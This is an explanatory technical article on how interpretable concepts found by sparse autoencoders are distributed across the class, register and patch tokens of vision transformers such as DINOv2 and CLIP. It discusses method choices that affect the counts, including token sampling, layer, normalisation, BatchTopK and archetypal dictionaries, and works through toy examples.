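# How interpretable concepts are distributed across class, register and patch tokens in vision transformers

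## Token types and concepts in a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that represents an image as a set of vectors called tokens. Each small square of the image has a patch token, a class token summarises the whole image, and many recent models add a few register tokens that serve as working space. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke the tokens of Meta's DINOv2 model down into 32,000 recurring components, or concepts. They found one concept that was active only on the class token and hundreds that were active only on registers.

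The imbalance is surprising because most users take the class token as the model's description of an image, whereas the model discards its registers at the end. The architecture, the training or the method that extracts the concepts could be responsible, and telling these apart requires some detail about each.

### One image, 261 tokens

DINOv2-B, the base-sized model that Fel and colleagues studied, cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. A patch holds 588 numbers (196 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear map turns them into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The model then adds a positional embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid. Without it, the later layers would have no information about where a patch came from.

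The model adds five vectors to the 256 patch tokens, and none of the five comes from the image. One is the class token. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, borrowed it from text transformers, where an extra token collects what a classifier needs. The same paper found that averaging the patch tokens instead worked about as well, given a different learning rate. The other four vectors are registers. The total is 261 vectors of 768 numbers each, which matches the count in Meta's *Model Card* for DINOv2.

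The class token and the registers start from learned values that are the same for every image, so any information they later hold about a particular image must have come from other tokens. The class token receives its own positional embedding, but the registers are added after that step and receive none. Each register has its own starting vector. If two registers started from the same vector, they would stay identical through every layer, because the model applies the same operations to both.

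The 261 vectors now pass through twelve blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a block changes the vector x of token i like this:

x_i ← x_i + Attention_i(x_1, …, x_261)

x_i ← x_i + MLP(x_i)

The plus signs mean that both layers compute an update and add it to the token's vector instead of replacing the vector. Each token's vector is therefore a running total of its starting value and all the updates so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

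Attention itself is weighted averaging. Each block has twelve attention heads that work in parallel. For a given token, a head computes a score s_j for every token j, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the tokens' "value" vectors v_j (learned linear transformations of their current vectors) with those weights:

y = Σ_j α_j v_j, where α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

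If a register had scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three patches, and there were no other tokens, the weights would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The block passes each head's average through one more linear map and adds up the results to get the update.

Because of this mixing, a concept can be active in a different place from the evidence for it. Fel and colleagues found examples that they call "Elsewhere" concepts. One is active on the patches around a rabbit but not on the rabbit, and it vanishes when they remove the rabbit from the picture. Likewise, the evidence for a concept on a register or the class token always lies in pixels that belong to other tokens.

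All token types pass through the same weights, but their activations differ. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares class and patch tokens at successive points in the network. The normalisation step before attention, which rescales each vector, brings the similarity between the two types close to zero, and attention then raises it again. Some of the vector's dimensions serve only one token type, and the two types share fewer dimensions in deeper layers. This comparison used the activations themselves, so at least some separation between class and patch tokens exists independently of any method trained to find concepts. It does not establish how registers compare with either type.

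### Which tokens the training losses act on

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trains a student network on unlabelled images to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The student matches the teacher's output separately for the class token and for the patches.

For the class token, student and teacher receive different crops of the same image. A small extra network, or head, converts each class token into scores over a large set of prototypes, which are learned reference categories without names (about 128,000 of them). After normalisation these scores become two probability distributions, p_s for the student and p_t for the teacher, and the image-level loss is

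L = −Σ p_t log p_s

For a given teacher output, this loss is smallest when the two distributions agree. Training therefore favours a class token that keeps what two crops of an image share, such as the kind of object or scene, and drops what differs between them.

The patch-level loss has the same form but a different target. The student receives the image with some patches replaced by a learned mask token, the teacher receives the full image, and the loss compares their outputs at each masked position. To match the teacher, the student has to infer what belongs at that position. When Oquab and colleagues removed this term, the score on ADE20k, a benchmark for labelling every pixel of a scene, fell from 47.1 to 44.2, while ImageNet classification accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%. So the patch loss mostly affects local information.

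A regulariser called KoLeo pushes apart the vectors in a batch of images by penalising small distances between nearest neighbours. According to the *Model Card*, it acts on class tokens.

None of these terms acts directly on the registers. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023), which introduced registers to vision transformers, uses only the class and patch outputs, both during training and afterwards. Training still shapes the registers indirectly. Class and patch tokens take in register content through attention, so a register that supplies something useful lowers the loss. But no other token can take in what the last block adds to a register, so that update doesn't affect the loss. It is a by-product of weights that training tuned for the other tokens, which is a reason for some caution about concepts found in a register's final vector.

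Meta trained its largest DINOv2 model, ViT-g, with 1.1 billion parameters, as described above. Oquab and colleagues instead distilled DINOv2-B by training it to reproduce the outputs of a frozen, fully trained ViT-g. They dropped the masking and applied the patch loss to the two large crops of each image. The patch tokens in DINOv2-B were therefore not trained with a masked-patch loss, although each still had a target at its own position. The version with registers was distilled from a ViT-g that also had registers. No term in the loss compares the two models' registers, so the smaller model learned to use its registers without a direct target for them.

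| Token type | Number | Starting value | Target during distillation | Use of the final vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 256 | Pixels of one square, plus position | The teacher's patch token at the same place | Description of that part of the image |
| Class | 1 | Learned constant, plus position | The teacher's class token | Summary of the whole image |
| Register | 4 | Learned constants, no position | None | None |

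Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, which have no target and are not used at the output, to fix a defect in the patch tokens. In ViT-g without registers, about 2% of patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers were mostly on plain background. They held less information than other patches about their own position and pixels, but more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was using uninformative patches to store and process global information, and that these patches lost local information as a result. When they added registers for this purpose, the outliers disappeared.

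The register-only concepts may be the contents of that storage, but the history of registers is not enough to show this for DINOv2-B. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) found no outlier tokens in the model of that size to begin with.

### Concepts as directions

The 768 numbers in a token carry no labels. To get from numbers to concepts, Fel and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis. It states that a vector a in a network's activations is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set:

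a = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_c d_c

The directions d_j are the atoms, the whole set is the dictionary, and the codes z_j give the amount of each atom. Three conditions give the hypothesis its content:

- The dictionary has many more atoms than the vector has coordinates (c is much larger than 768).
- Any two atoms, scaled to length one, are nearly perpendicular: their dot product is at most some small ε in absolute value.
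- At most k codes are non-zero, and k is tiny compared with c.

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Fel and colleagues computed an arrangement of 32,000 directions in which the largest dot product was about 0.066, so every pair was within four degrees of a right angle. A model that used such an arrangement could represent tens of thousands of features with little interference if only a few were active at a time.

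Finding the atoms is then a problem of matrix factorisation. Stack the tokens of n images into a matrix A with 261n rows and 768 columns, and look for a matrix of codes Z and a dictionary D such that

A ≈ ZD

with as small a squared error as possible, no negative codes, and few non-zero codes in each row of Z. A small invented example shows how to read the result. Let the vectors have three coordinates and the dictionary four atoms:

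d_1 = (1, 0, 0), d_2 = (0, 1, 0), d_3 = (0, 0, 1), d_4 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Allow at most two non-zero codes per token, and take one token of each type.

| Token | Vector a | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 | z_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | (3, 0, 2) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Class | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Register | (1.2, 1.6, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The register's vector is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1). It also equals 1.2 d_1 + 1.6 d_2 + 1 d_3, which doesn't use d_4, but that takes three codes and breaks the limit. With a looser limit, d_1 and d_2 could both have been active on the register instead of d_4, and the table would have shown no register-only atom. Which concepts look exclusive to a token type can therefore depend on a setting of the method as well as on the model.

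Each row of the table describes a token, and each column of codes describes a concept. In this toy case, d_3 is active on all three tokens and d_4 only on the register. Showing that a real concept is exclusive to one token type would require the same pattern over a great many images. Even then, its activation pattern might not match anything a person would recognise, because "concept" here means only an atom together with the pattern of inputs and tokens on which it is active.

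A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a factorisation. Its encoder takes a token's 768 numbers and computes one score for each atom. A selection step keeps the largest scores and sets the others to zero, which gives the codes. The decoder multiplies each remaining code by its atom and adds the results. Training adjusts the encoder and atoms together until the sum comes close to the original vector. Fel and colleagues used 32,000 atoms and an average of eight active codes per token. The number varies between tokens because their selection step ranks the scores of a whole batch together. Their reconstruction accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

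The SAE receives no information about which rows of A are patch, class or register tokens. It can still learn concepts exclusive to one token type, because the type can be recovered from the vectors. Fel and colleagues found that a linear classifier could still identify class and register tokens in the final layers, many layers after a patch's exact position had become hard to recover. A component that every class token shares is a good candidate for an atom, since including it reduces the reconstruction error on every image. Such a concept would mark the token's type and carry no information about the image.

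Fel and colleagues themselves question the hypothesis that concepts are nearly perpendicular directions. Their atoms overlap more than that hypothesis would allow, and the dictionary concentrates on fewer dimensions than random directions would. A few concepts are weakly active almost everywhere and encode position. Their alternative starts from the attention formula above. A weighted average of value vectors always lies in the region that those vectors span, and a block adds up one such average per head. On this view, a token is a sum of blends between landmark points (a bit of "rabbit" among animals, a bit of "brown" among colours), and a concept is a region around a landmark instead of a direction that can extend without limit. They offer this as a working hypothesis with preliminary evidence. If it is right, an SAE still describes the activations, but it may split one region into several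 atoms, and the number of atoms exclusive to a token type would then be a poor measure of how many distinct concepts are exclusive to it.

### Why not single neurons?

A dictionary is an extra model with its own settings and errors, so studying the network's neurons one at a time would be simpler. For years, most interpretability researchers thought this was hopeless because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In making the case for dictionaries, Anthropic (2023) repeats the standard example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons has to spread each feature over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features.

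In autumn 2026 several researchers disputed this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread its main examples. He attributes the tangle in Inception v1 to architectural problems and weak tools, and reports that ordinary architectural improvements make 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. According to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), he says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch.

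More controlled evidence comes from language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open language models and found that larger models need a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons for each token. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a clear role, an explanation may therefore involve too many neurons to be short.

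Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a neuron. Fel and colleagues show that their atoms spread over many of the 768 coordinates of a token's vector, which is good evidence that single coordinates are the wrong unit in DINOv2. The work of autumn 2026 concerns the hidden units inside the MLPs. DINOv2-B has 3,072 of these units in each of its twelve blocks, or 36,864 in total, slightly more than the 32,000 atoms in the dictionary. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each hidden unit adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. It therefore has a direction and a strength, as an atom does. Recording which tokens each unit is active on could show whether the imbalance between class token and registers appears without any SAE.

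## Choosing the tokens, layer and dictionary

The number of token-exclusive concepts a researcher finds in a model depends partly on which tokens go into the SAE, which layer they come from, how they are rescaled, and how large and sparse the dictionary is. Some of these choices affect only the precision of the result, while others determine whether the data can show exclusivity at all.

### One dictionary or several

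Fel and colleagues trained a single dictionary on all 261 tokens of every image. Each atom therefore has a code for every token, and the register-only concepts are the atoms whose codes are above zero only on register tokens. A zero on the class token is informative because the dictionary included that atom when the SAE encoded the token.

The alternative is a separate dictionary for each token type. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, released dictionaries of both kinds for CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, which has a class token and patch tokens but no registers. Some of their SAEs received only class tokens, some only patch tokens, and some both. In a class-only SAE, every atom is class-only by construction. To find out whether a patch dictionary contains the same concept, a researcher has to compare the atoms of the two dictionaries, for instance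 by cosine similarity:

cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

This is 1 if the atoms d and e point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A class atom with no close counterpart among the patch atoms may be exclusive to the class token.

It is hard to decide how high the cosine between two atoms must be to count as a match. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best match among 32,000 other random directions has a cosine of only about 0.15, so a match at that level is no better than chance. Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary SAEs learn inconsistent features from one training run to the next, so a class atom can lack a partner simply because the other SAE started from different random weights. A fair comparison needs a control in which two SAEs train on the same class tokens. If 60% of atoms had a partner in that control and 55% had one between the class and patch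 dictionaries, only the five-point gap would be evidence of exclusivity.

Separate dictionaries can also hide a concept. Most SAEs add a learned constant vector to every reconstruction. An SAE trained only on class tokens can put whatever those tokens have in common into that constant, without using an atom. A shared dictionary has one constant for all token types, so it has to represent the common part of the class tokens with an atom. Fel and colleagues found only one concept exclusive to class tokens. It fires on the class token of every image, so a class-only SAE could absorb it into the constant.

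Separate dictionaries are more useful for studying how varied a token type's content is. In the class-only SAEs of Joseph and colleagues, more than 97% of the 49,152 atoms were in use after CLIP's last block, so the class token's content can be very varied. If DINOv2's class token is similar, its single exclusive concept would mean that the rest of its content uses atoms that also fire on other token types, not that it has little content. CLIP is only a loose guide to DINOv2, because CLIP's training loss acts on the class token alone, while DINOv2's also acts on patches.

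### One class token for every 256 patches

A shared dictionary also has a drawback, because it receives very unequal numbers of each token type. The table shows how many tokens of each type Fel and colleagues' SAE would receive in one pass through the 1.4 million images they used. The last column divides the SAE's 32,000 atoms in the same proportions.

| Token type | Per image | Share of tokens | In 1.4 million images | Proportional share of atoms |
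|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 256 | 98.1% | 358.4 million | 31,387 |
| Register | 4 | 1.5% | 5.6 million | 490 |
| Class | 1 | 0.4% | 1.4 million | 123 |

The SAE minimises the total squared error over all these tokens, so reconstructing the class token well reduces the error only slightly. If all tokens varied equally, failing completely on the class token would lower the explained variance by only about 0.4 percentage points. The explained variance of more than 88% for the whole dictionary therefore mostly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs patch tokens. Reporting it separately for each token type would be better.

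The last column is a crude baseline, since the number of atoms need not be proportional to the number of tokens, and many atoms fire on several token types. By this baseline, the class-only count looks odd because it is one rather than about 123, while the hundreds of register-only concepts are roughly what we would expect. There are four times as many register tokens as class tokens, but hundreds of times as many register-only concepts as class-only ones, so the number of tokens alone can't explain the difference.

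The small number of class tokens might still explain why there is only one class-only concept, because an SAE needs enough examples of a pattern to learn an atom for it. A concept that occurs in one image in 10,000 appears in 140 of 1.4 million images. That gives 2,800 examples if it covers 20 patches in each image, but only 140 if it occurs only on the class token. Rare class-only concepts could therefore fall below the number needed while equally rare patch concepts stay above it. Training an SAE on one class token, one random register and one random patch per image would test this, since each type would make up a third of the data. If the SAE still learned only one class-only concept, token numbers would not be the reason.

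### Layer

Fel and colleagues take their tokens from the model's output. This suits their main purpose, finding out which concepts classification, segmentation and depth estimation use, because those tasks use the output. It suits registers less well, because a register's final update reaches no other token, so a concept that first appears there can't be part of the model's working memory. To study what registers supply to other tokens, a researcher should take the registers from an earlier layer.

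Before the first block, the class token and the four registers have fixed starting values. A dictionary could describe each of them with one atom, which would give a baseline of one class-only and four register-only concepts in any model of this design. Any further exclusive concepts must come from what the tokens take in through attention. The output of DINOv2-B has far more register-only concepts than this baseline, but only one class-only concept.

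In CLIP, the class token changes with depth. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with a sparsity penalty on class tokens alone, and these used only 2.5% of their atoms after the third block but nearly all of them after the eleventh and twelfth. In their SAEs trained on both class and patch tokens, the average number of atoms active on a class token rose from 40 after the first block to 1,189 after the last. A count of exclusive concepts at one layer therefore shouldn't be generalized to the whole model.

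The meaning of the atoms also changes with the layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on four layers of CLIP. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top atoms in layer 11 responded to the bridge as an object, while those in layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. The top atoms in layer 2 were harder to interpret and depended mostly on the individual patch. The post *CLIP-Scope?* reports that layer 20 of a larger CLIP model had the atoms with the clearest single meanings, with the caveat that none of its results were shown rigorously. The best layer for interpreting atoms may not be the best one for comparing token types.

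### Normalisation

Squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, so longer tokens count for more in training. If registers were three times as long as other tokens and the SAE made the same relative error on all of them, each register would contribute nine times as much to the loss as a non-register token. The four registers together would then account for about 12% of the loss instead of 1.5%. Massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, could distort the loss even more.

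In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) subtract the mean activation from every vector and then scale the result to length one. This gives every token the same weight, but the SAE no longer has any information about length, the property that distinguishes outlier tokens.

With several token types, the choice of mean to subtract also matters. Patches make up 98% of the data, so the mean over all tokens is almost the patch mean. Subtracting it leaves the constant difference between class tokens and patches in place, whereas subtracting each type's own mean removes it. This suggests a simple way to test whether the one class-only concept in DINOv2 only marks the token's type. If it does, it should disappear when the class tokens have their own mean subtracted. Any class-only concepts that remained would have to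 carry information about the image.

### Sparsity and dictionary size

One way to limit the number of active atoms is to add a penalty to the loss:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

Here â is the reconstruction of the token's vector a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the codes z_j, so a larger λ leaves fewer atoms active. TopK instead keeps the k largest scores for every token, regardless of its content.

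Fel and colleagues used BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, developed for language models. It pools the scores of all n tokens in a batch and keeps the n × k largest. The average number of active codes per token is still k, but single tokens can have more or fewer. An invented batch of three tokens, with four atoms and k = 2, shows the difference:

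| Token | Scores for atoms 1 to 4 | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5, 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Class | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8 | nothing |
| Register | 6, 4, 3, 2 | 6, 4 | 6, 4, 3, 2 |

Both rules keep six codes. Under TopK, atoms 1 and 2 are active on all three tokens, and no atom is exclusive to one token. Under BatchTopK, atoms 3 and 4 look register-only because the register's scores for them were larger, although all three tokens had positive scores. Scores tend to grow with the length of a token's vector, so normalisation matters more with BatchTopK.

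*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the same difference mathematically. TopK amounts to a separate sparsity penalty for each token, chosen so that exactly k codes remain active, while BatchTopK amounts to one penalty shared by all tokens in the batch. Under BatchTopK, codes on register and class tokens therefore have to pass the same threshold, which makes it reasonable to compare token types as long as their scores are on the same scale.

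After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch-dependent rule with a fixed threshold, which is the average of the smallest surviving score in each of many batches. An atom is active wherever its score is above the threshold, so the codes for one input no longer depend on the rest of the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The threshold is the same for every atom and every token type.

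Bussmann and colleagues found that, in a language model, BatchTopK used a single atom on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few atoms were mainly the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which carries little information. BatchTopK also gave better reconstruction than TopK for the same average number of active atoms. In an image model, the class token could instead use more codes than average. With an average of eight codes per token, DINOv2's 261 tokens share about 2,088 codes per image. If the class token had 30 instead of eight, the other 260 tokens would lose fewer than 0.1 codes each. The budget therefore leaves room for a detailed description of the class token, but the token could still get few codes if their scores were low. Fel and colleagues report that average activation is higher on the class token and registers than on patches, which makes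 it less likely that the class token was left with almost no codes. But average activation depends on both the number of codes and their strength, so only a direct count would settle the question.

A class token may look far simpler than the patches mainly because the SAE was trained with a strict sparsity penalty. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's class and patch tokens together, with several values of the sparsity penalty (λ). For the output of the fifth block's MLP, the strongest penalty left an average of 406 atoms active per token but only 16 on the class token, a ratio of 25 to 1. With a penalty one-tenth as strong for the same layer, the numbers were 1,975 and 1,114, less than 2 to 1. The weaker penalty also gave a better reconstruction, with 98% of the variance explained instead of 77%.

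The size of the dictionary matters for a similar reason. A small dictionary might have one "dog" atom that fires on both patches and the class token, while a larger one could have a separate atom for each. Reconstruction error is not a good guide to the right size. When Lim and colleagues quadrupled the size of a dictionary for CLIP's class token, the error fell by only about a tenth, and the average number of active atoms fell from 36 to 28. Because no size is clearly right, a count such as "hundreds of register-only concepts" is more convincing if the proportions hold across several sizes.

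### Atoms made from real activations

Fel and colleagues wanted a dictionary that would come out much the same if they trained it again, so they used an archetypal SAE. Every atom in an archetypal SAE has to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The atoms therefore lie in the convex hull of the activations, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

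Applying this to every token would be impractical. With 1.4 million images, the matrix of weights would have about 12 trillion entries. Fel and colleagues therefore used k-means clustering, which groups similar vectors and represents each group by its average, or centroid. They kept 128,000 centroids and wrote the dictionary as

D = SC

where C contains the centroids and each row of S contains the weights for one atom. Even so, S has about four billion entries, compared with 25 million numbers in D itself.

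In a two-dimensional example with centroids (4, 0) and (0, 2), the constraint allows weights of 0.25 and 0.75, which give the atom (1, 1.5). No permitted weights give (4, −2), the difference between the centroids. An ordinary SAE could learn an atom for what class tokens have and patch tokens lack. In an archetypal SAE, that difference may lie outside the hull, and the nearest permitted atom may look more like an average class token.

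*Archetypal SAE*, the paper that introduced the method, reports that the constraint makes dictionaries considerably more stable. It also reports that a relaxed version, which lets atoms leave the hull slightly, matches the best reconstruction results of other SAEs. Fel and colleagues say in their discussion that they used the relaxed version. Stability makes it less likely that the register-only concepts are an accident of one training run, but it does not protect against a bias that the method repeats on every run.

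The centroids are one possible source of such a bias. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proves that replacing the data with a smaller set of points loses nothing if the set includes the extreme points of the data. Centroids are averages, so they generally lie inside the data's convex hull and miss those extreme points. If k-means divided its centroids in proportion to the tokens, about 490 of the 128,000 would represent class tokens and about 1,960 would represent registers. The real numbers could be higher or lower, because k-means also depends on distances between tokens. If few centroids represented class tokens, the dictionary would have few points from which to build class-only atoms, and the relaxation might not make up for it. Counting the centroids for each token type would be an easy check.

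### Existing designs

The table compares the main designs. Only a dictionary trained on several token types can show exclusivity directly.

| Work | Model | Tokens in each dictionary | Atoms | Method | Direct test of exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2-B with registers | All 261 | 32,000 | Archetypal SAE, 128,000 centroids, BatchTopK with 8 active on average, more than 88% of variance explained | Class, register and patch |
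| Lim and colleagues (PatchSAE) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | All 197 | 49,152 | Sparsity penalty | Class and patch |
| Joseph and colleagues (*Steering CLIP*) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | All 50 | 49,152 | Sparsity penalty or TopK | Class and patch |
| Joseph and colleagues (*Prisma*) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Both types, class only or patch only | 49,152 | Sparsity penalty or TopK | Only the SAEs trained on both |
| *CLIP-Scope?* | CLIP | All 257 | 65,536 | TopK | Class and patch |
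| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2 | Patch only | 24,576 | Sparsity penalty | None |

Several of the CLIP dictionaries could show how many concepts are class-only, but most were made for other purposes. PatchSAE, for example, ranks concepts in an image by the number of patches on which they are active. A concept that occurred only on the class token could score at most one, however important it was. *CLIP-Scope?* plots the reconstruction error for every token except the class token. Its SAEs each trained on 1.2 billion tokens, of which about 4.7 million would be class tokens, so there is plenty of data for counting class-only concepts.

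The CLIP results allow a comparison of how easily an SAE can describe each token type, but the number of active atoms is a poor measure of this. With identical settings, Lim and colleagues found an average of 25 active atoms in a class-only SAE and 149 in an SAE trained on all tokens. The second figure averages 196 patches and one class token, so it gives almost no information about the class token in the shared dictionary. In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues used sparsity penalties that differed by many orders of magnitude between SAEs. Their patch-only SAE has 89 active atoms per token for the eleventh block and 829 for the twelfth. The penalty was more than 300 times as strong for the eleventh, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than a sudden change in the patches.

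TopK gives a fairer comparison because it fixes the number of active atoms. With 64 active atoms and the same dictionary size, the class-only SAEs in *Prisma* explain between 84% and 96% of the variance from the second block to the last. The all-token SAEs in *Steering CLIP* explain between 68% and 83%, which almost entirely reflects patches. The class-only SAEs explain more at all eleven layers, by 28 percentage points after the third block but only two after the tenth. So the class token is easier for an SAE to reconstruct than a typical patch, especially in early layers, when it has taken in little from the image.

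Joseph and colleagues also measured steerability, which is how strongly forcing a concept to be active pushes CLIP's predictions towards a few words. In deeper layers, 10–15% of concepts passed their threshold. In a sample of 12,000 concepts from the last layer, 1,322 passed, and about 100 of those could move all of the predicted probability to a single word. These figures don't separate class concepts from patch concepts, because the experiment activates each concept on every token. CLIP's output comes from the class token, so patches can't influence it after the last block's attention layer. Any effect of activating a concept after that layer must come from adding it to the class token, even if the concept normally fires only on patches.

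## Measuring which tokens a concept fires on

With a shared dictionary, every concept has a code on every token, so a researcher can measure where each concept tends to fire. Fel and colleagues averaged the activation of each of their 32,000 concepts at each of the 261 token positions and calculated how concentrated the averages were. They also counted the concepts that fired on only one type of token.

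### From codes to footprints

The codes form a matrix with one row for each token and one column for each concept. Every image contributes its 261 tokens in the same order, so the matrix can take the shape of a three-dimensional array: images × tokens × concepts. Write Z(m, t, j) for the code of concept j on token t of image m. Averaging over n images gives the concept's footprint:

ω_j(t) = (1/n) Σ_m Z(m, t, j)

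A concept's footprint is a list of 261 numbers, one for each token position. Fel and colleagues used 1.4 million images, so an array covering every image, token and concept would have about 12 trillion entries. Computing the footprints requires only a running total for each combination of token and concept, about 8.4 million in all.

Dividing a footprint by its sum turns it into proportions:

p_j(t) = ω_j(t) / Σ_s ω_j(s)

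The footprint entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the activation and high when many tokens have similar amounts:

H_j = −Σ_t p_j(t) ln p_j(t)

Tokens with a proportion of zero add nothing to the sum. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. An invented example with two images and four tokens shows the steps for one concept:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Class | Register |
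|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in image 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Code in image 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Footprint | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Proportion | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 |

The entropy is 0.45 nats, which is low because most of the activation is on the register. The concept also fired once on a patch, so it is not register-only.

A concept that never fires has a footprint of all zeros, which can't be converted to proportions, so it has to be left out. The Kempner Institute's *DinoVision* (2025), an online viewer for the 32,000 concepts, marks these dead concepts in a data field.

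### Reading the entropy

If a concept's average activation is the same on N tokens and zero on the rest, its entropy is ln N. Raising e to the power of the entropy therefore gives an effective number of tokens, which is easier to interpret than an entropy in nats. The concepts in the table are invented, and each activates equally on all the tokens it covers unless noted otherwise.

| Where the concept fires | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens | Share on class token | Share on registers | Share on patches |
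|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One register | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All four registers | 1.39 | 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Four corner patches | 1.39 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Bottom row of patches | 2.77 | 16 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Half on the registers, half on all patches | 4.16 | 64 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Left half of the grid | 4.85 | 128 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All patches | 5.55 | 256 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
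| All 261 tokens | 5.56 | 261 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 98.1% |

Entropy depends on how evenly a concept's activation is spread, not on which tokens it fires on, so a concept that fires equally on four registers has the same entropy as one that fires equally on four corner patches. The concept with half its activation on registers has the same entropy as one that covers a quarter of the image equally. Entropy is even less useful for finding patch-only concepts. A concept that fires equally on every patch but never on the class token or the four registers has an entropy only 0.02 nats below that of one that fires equally on all tokens.

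A high footprint entropy means that a concept has no fixed place across images. The concept may still cover only a small part of each image. Fel and colleagues found that the 50 most important concepts for segmentation all follow the outlines of objects. Such a concept might be active on 20 patches in one photograph and on 20 different ones in the next, so over many images its footprint would spread across the whole grid.

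Very rare concepts can look more localised than they are. A concept that fired on only ten tokens in the whole dataset can't have an entropy above ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if it has no preference for any position. Most concepts should fire often enough to avoid this problem. With an average of eight codes on each of 365 million tokens, the average concept fires about 91,000 times. For a concept with no preference, 1,300 independent firings of equal strength are enough to reduce the expected error to about 0.1 nats. Excluding concepts below a minimum number of firings would remove the doubtful cases.

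### Shares by token type

To separate registers from corner patches, a researcher can add up the proportions within each token type, as in the last three columns of the table. This goes beyond the procedure of Fel and colleagues, as do the corrections below. For a token type T,

share_j(T) = Σ_{t in T} p_j(t)

The share needs a correction for the number of tokens, because a concept with no preference would have 98.1% of its activation on patches. Dividing by the even share does this:

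corrected share = share_j(T) / (number of tokens of type T / 261)

If 90% of a concept's activation is on registers, the corrected share is 0.90 / (4/261), or about 59 times what it would be if the activation were spread evenly across all tokens.

The highest possible corrected share is 261 for the class token, about 65 for registers and 1.02 for patches. A corrected share of 60 is therefore close to the maximum for registers but far below it for the class token, where it means that 23% of the activation is on that token. For patches, the corrected share is nearly useless, and the plain share on the other five tokens is more informative.

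The correction assumes that a concept with no preference would be equally active on all tokens. However, Fel and colleagues found higher average activation on the class token and registers than on patches. A stricter baseline is each token type's share of the total activation across all concepts. If the average activation on the class token and on each register were twice that on a patch, the registers would have 3.0% of all activation instead of 1.5%, and the concept with 90% on registers would be at 30 times the baseline instead of 59.

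### Strength and frequency

A large average can come from frequent weak activations or from rare strong ones. The footprint is the product of the two:

ω_j(t) = f_j(t) × s_j(t)

Here f_j(t) is the fraction of images in which concept j fires on token t, and s_j(t) is its average strength when it does. A hypothetical concept might fire with strength 20 on all four registers of every image and strength 1 on a tenth of the patches. Registers would then account for 76% of its total activation but only 14% of its firings. It would look like a register concept with some noise on patches if judged by strength, but like a patch concept if judged by frequency.

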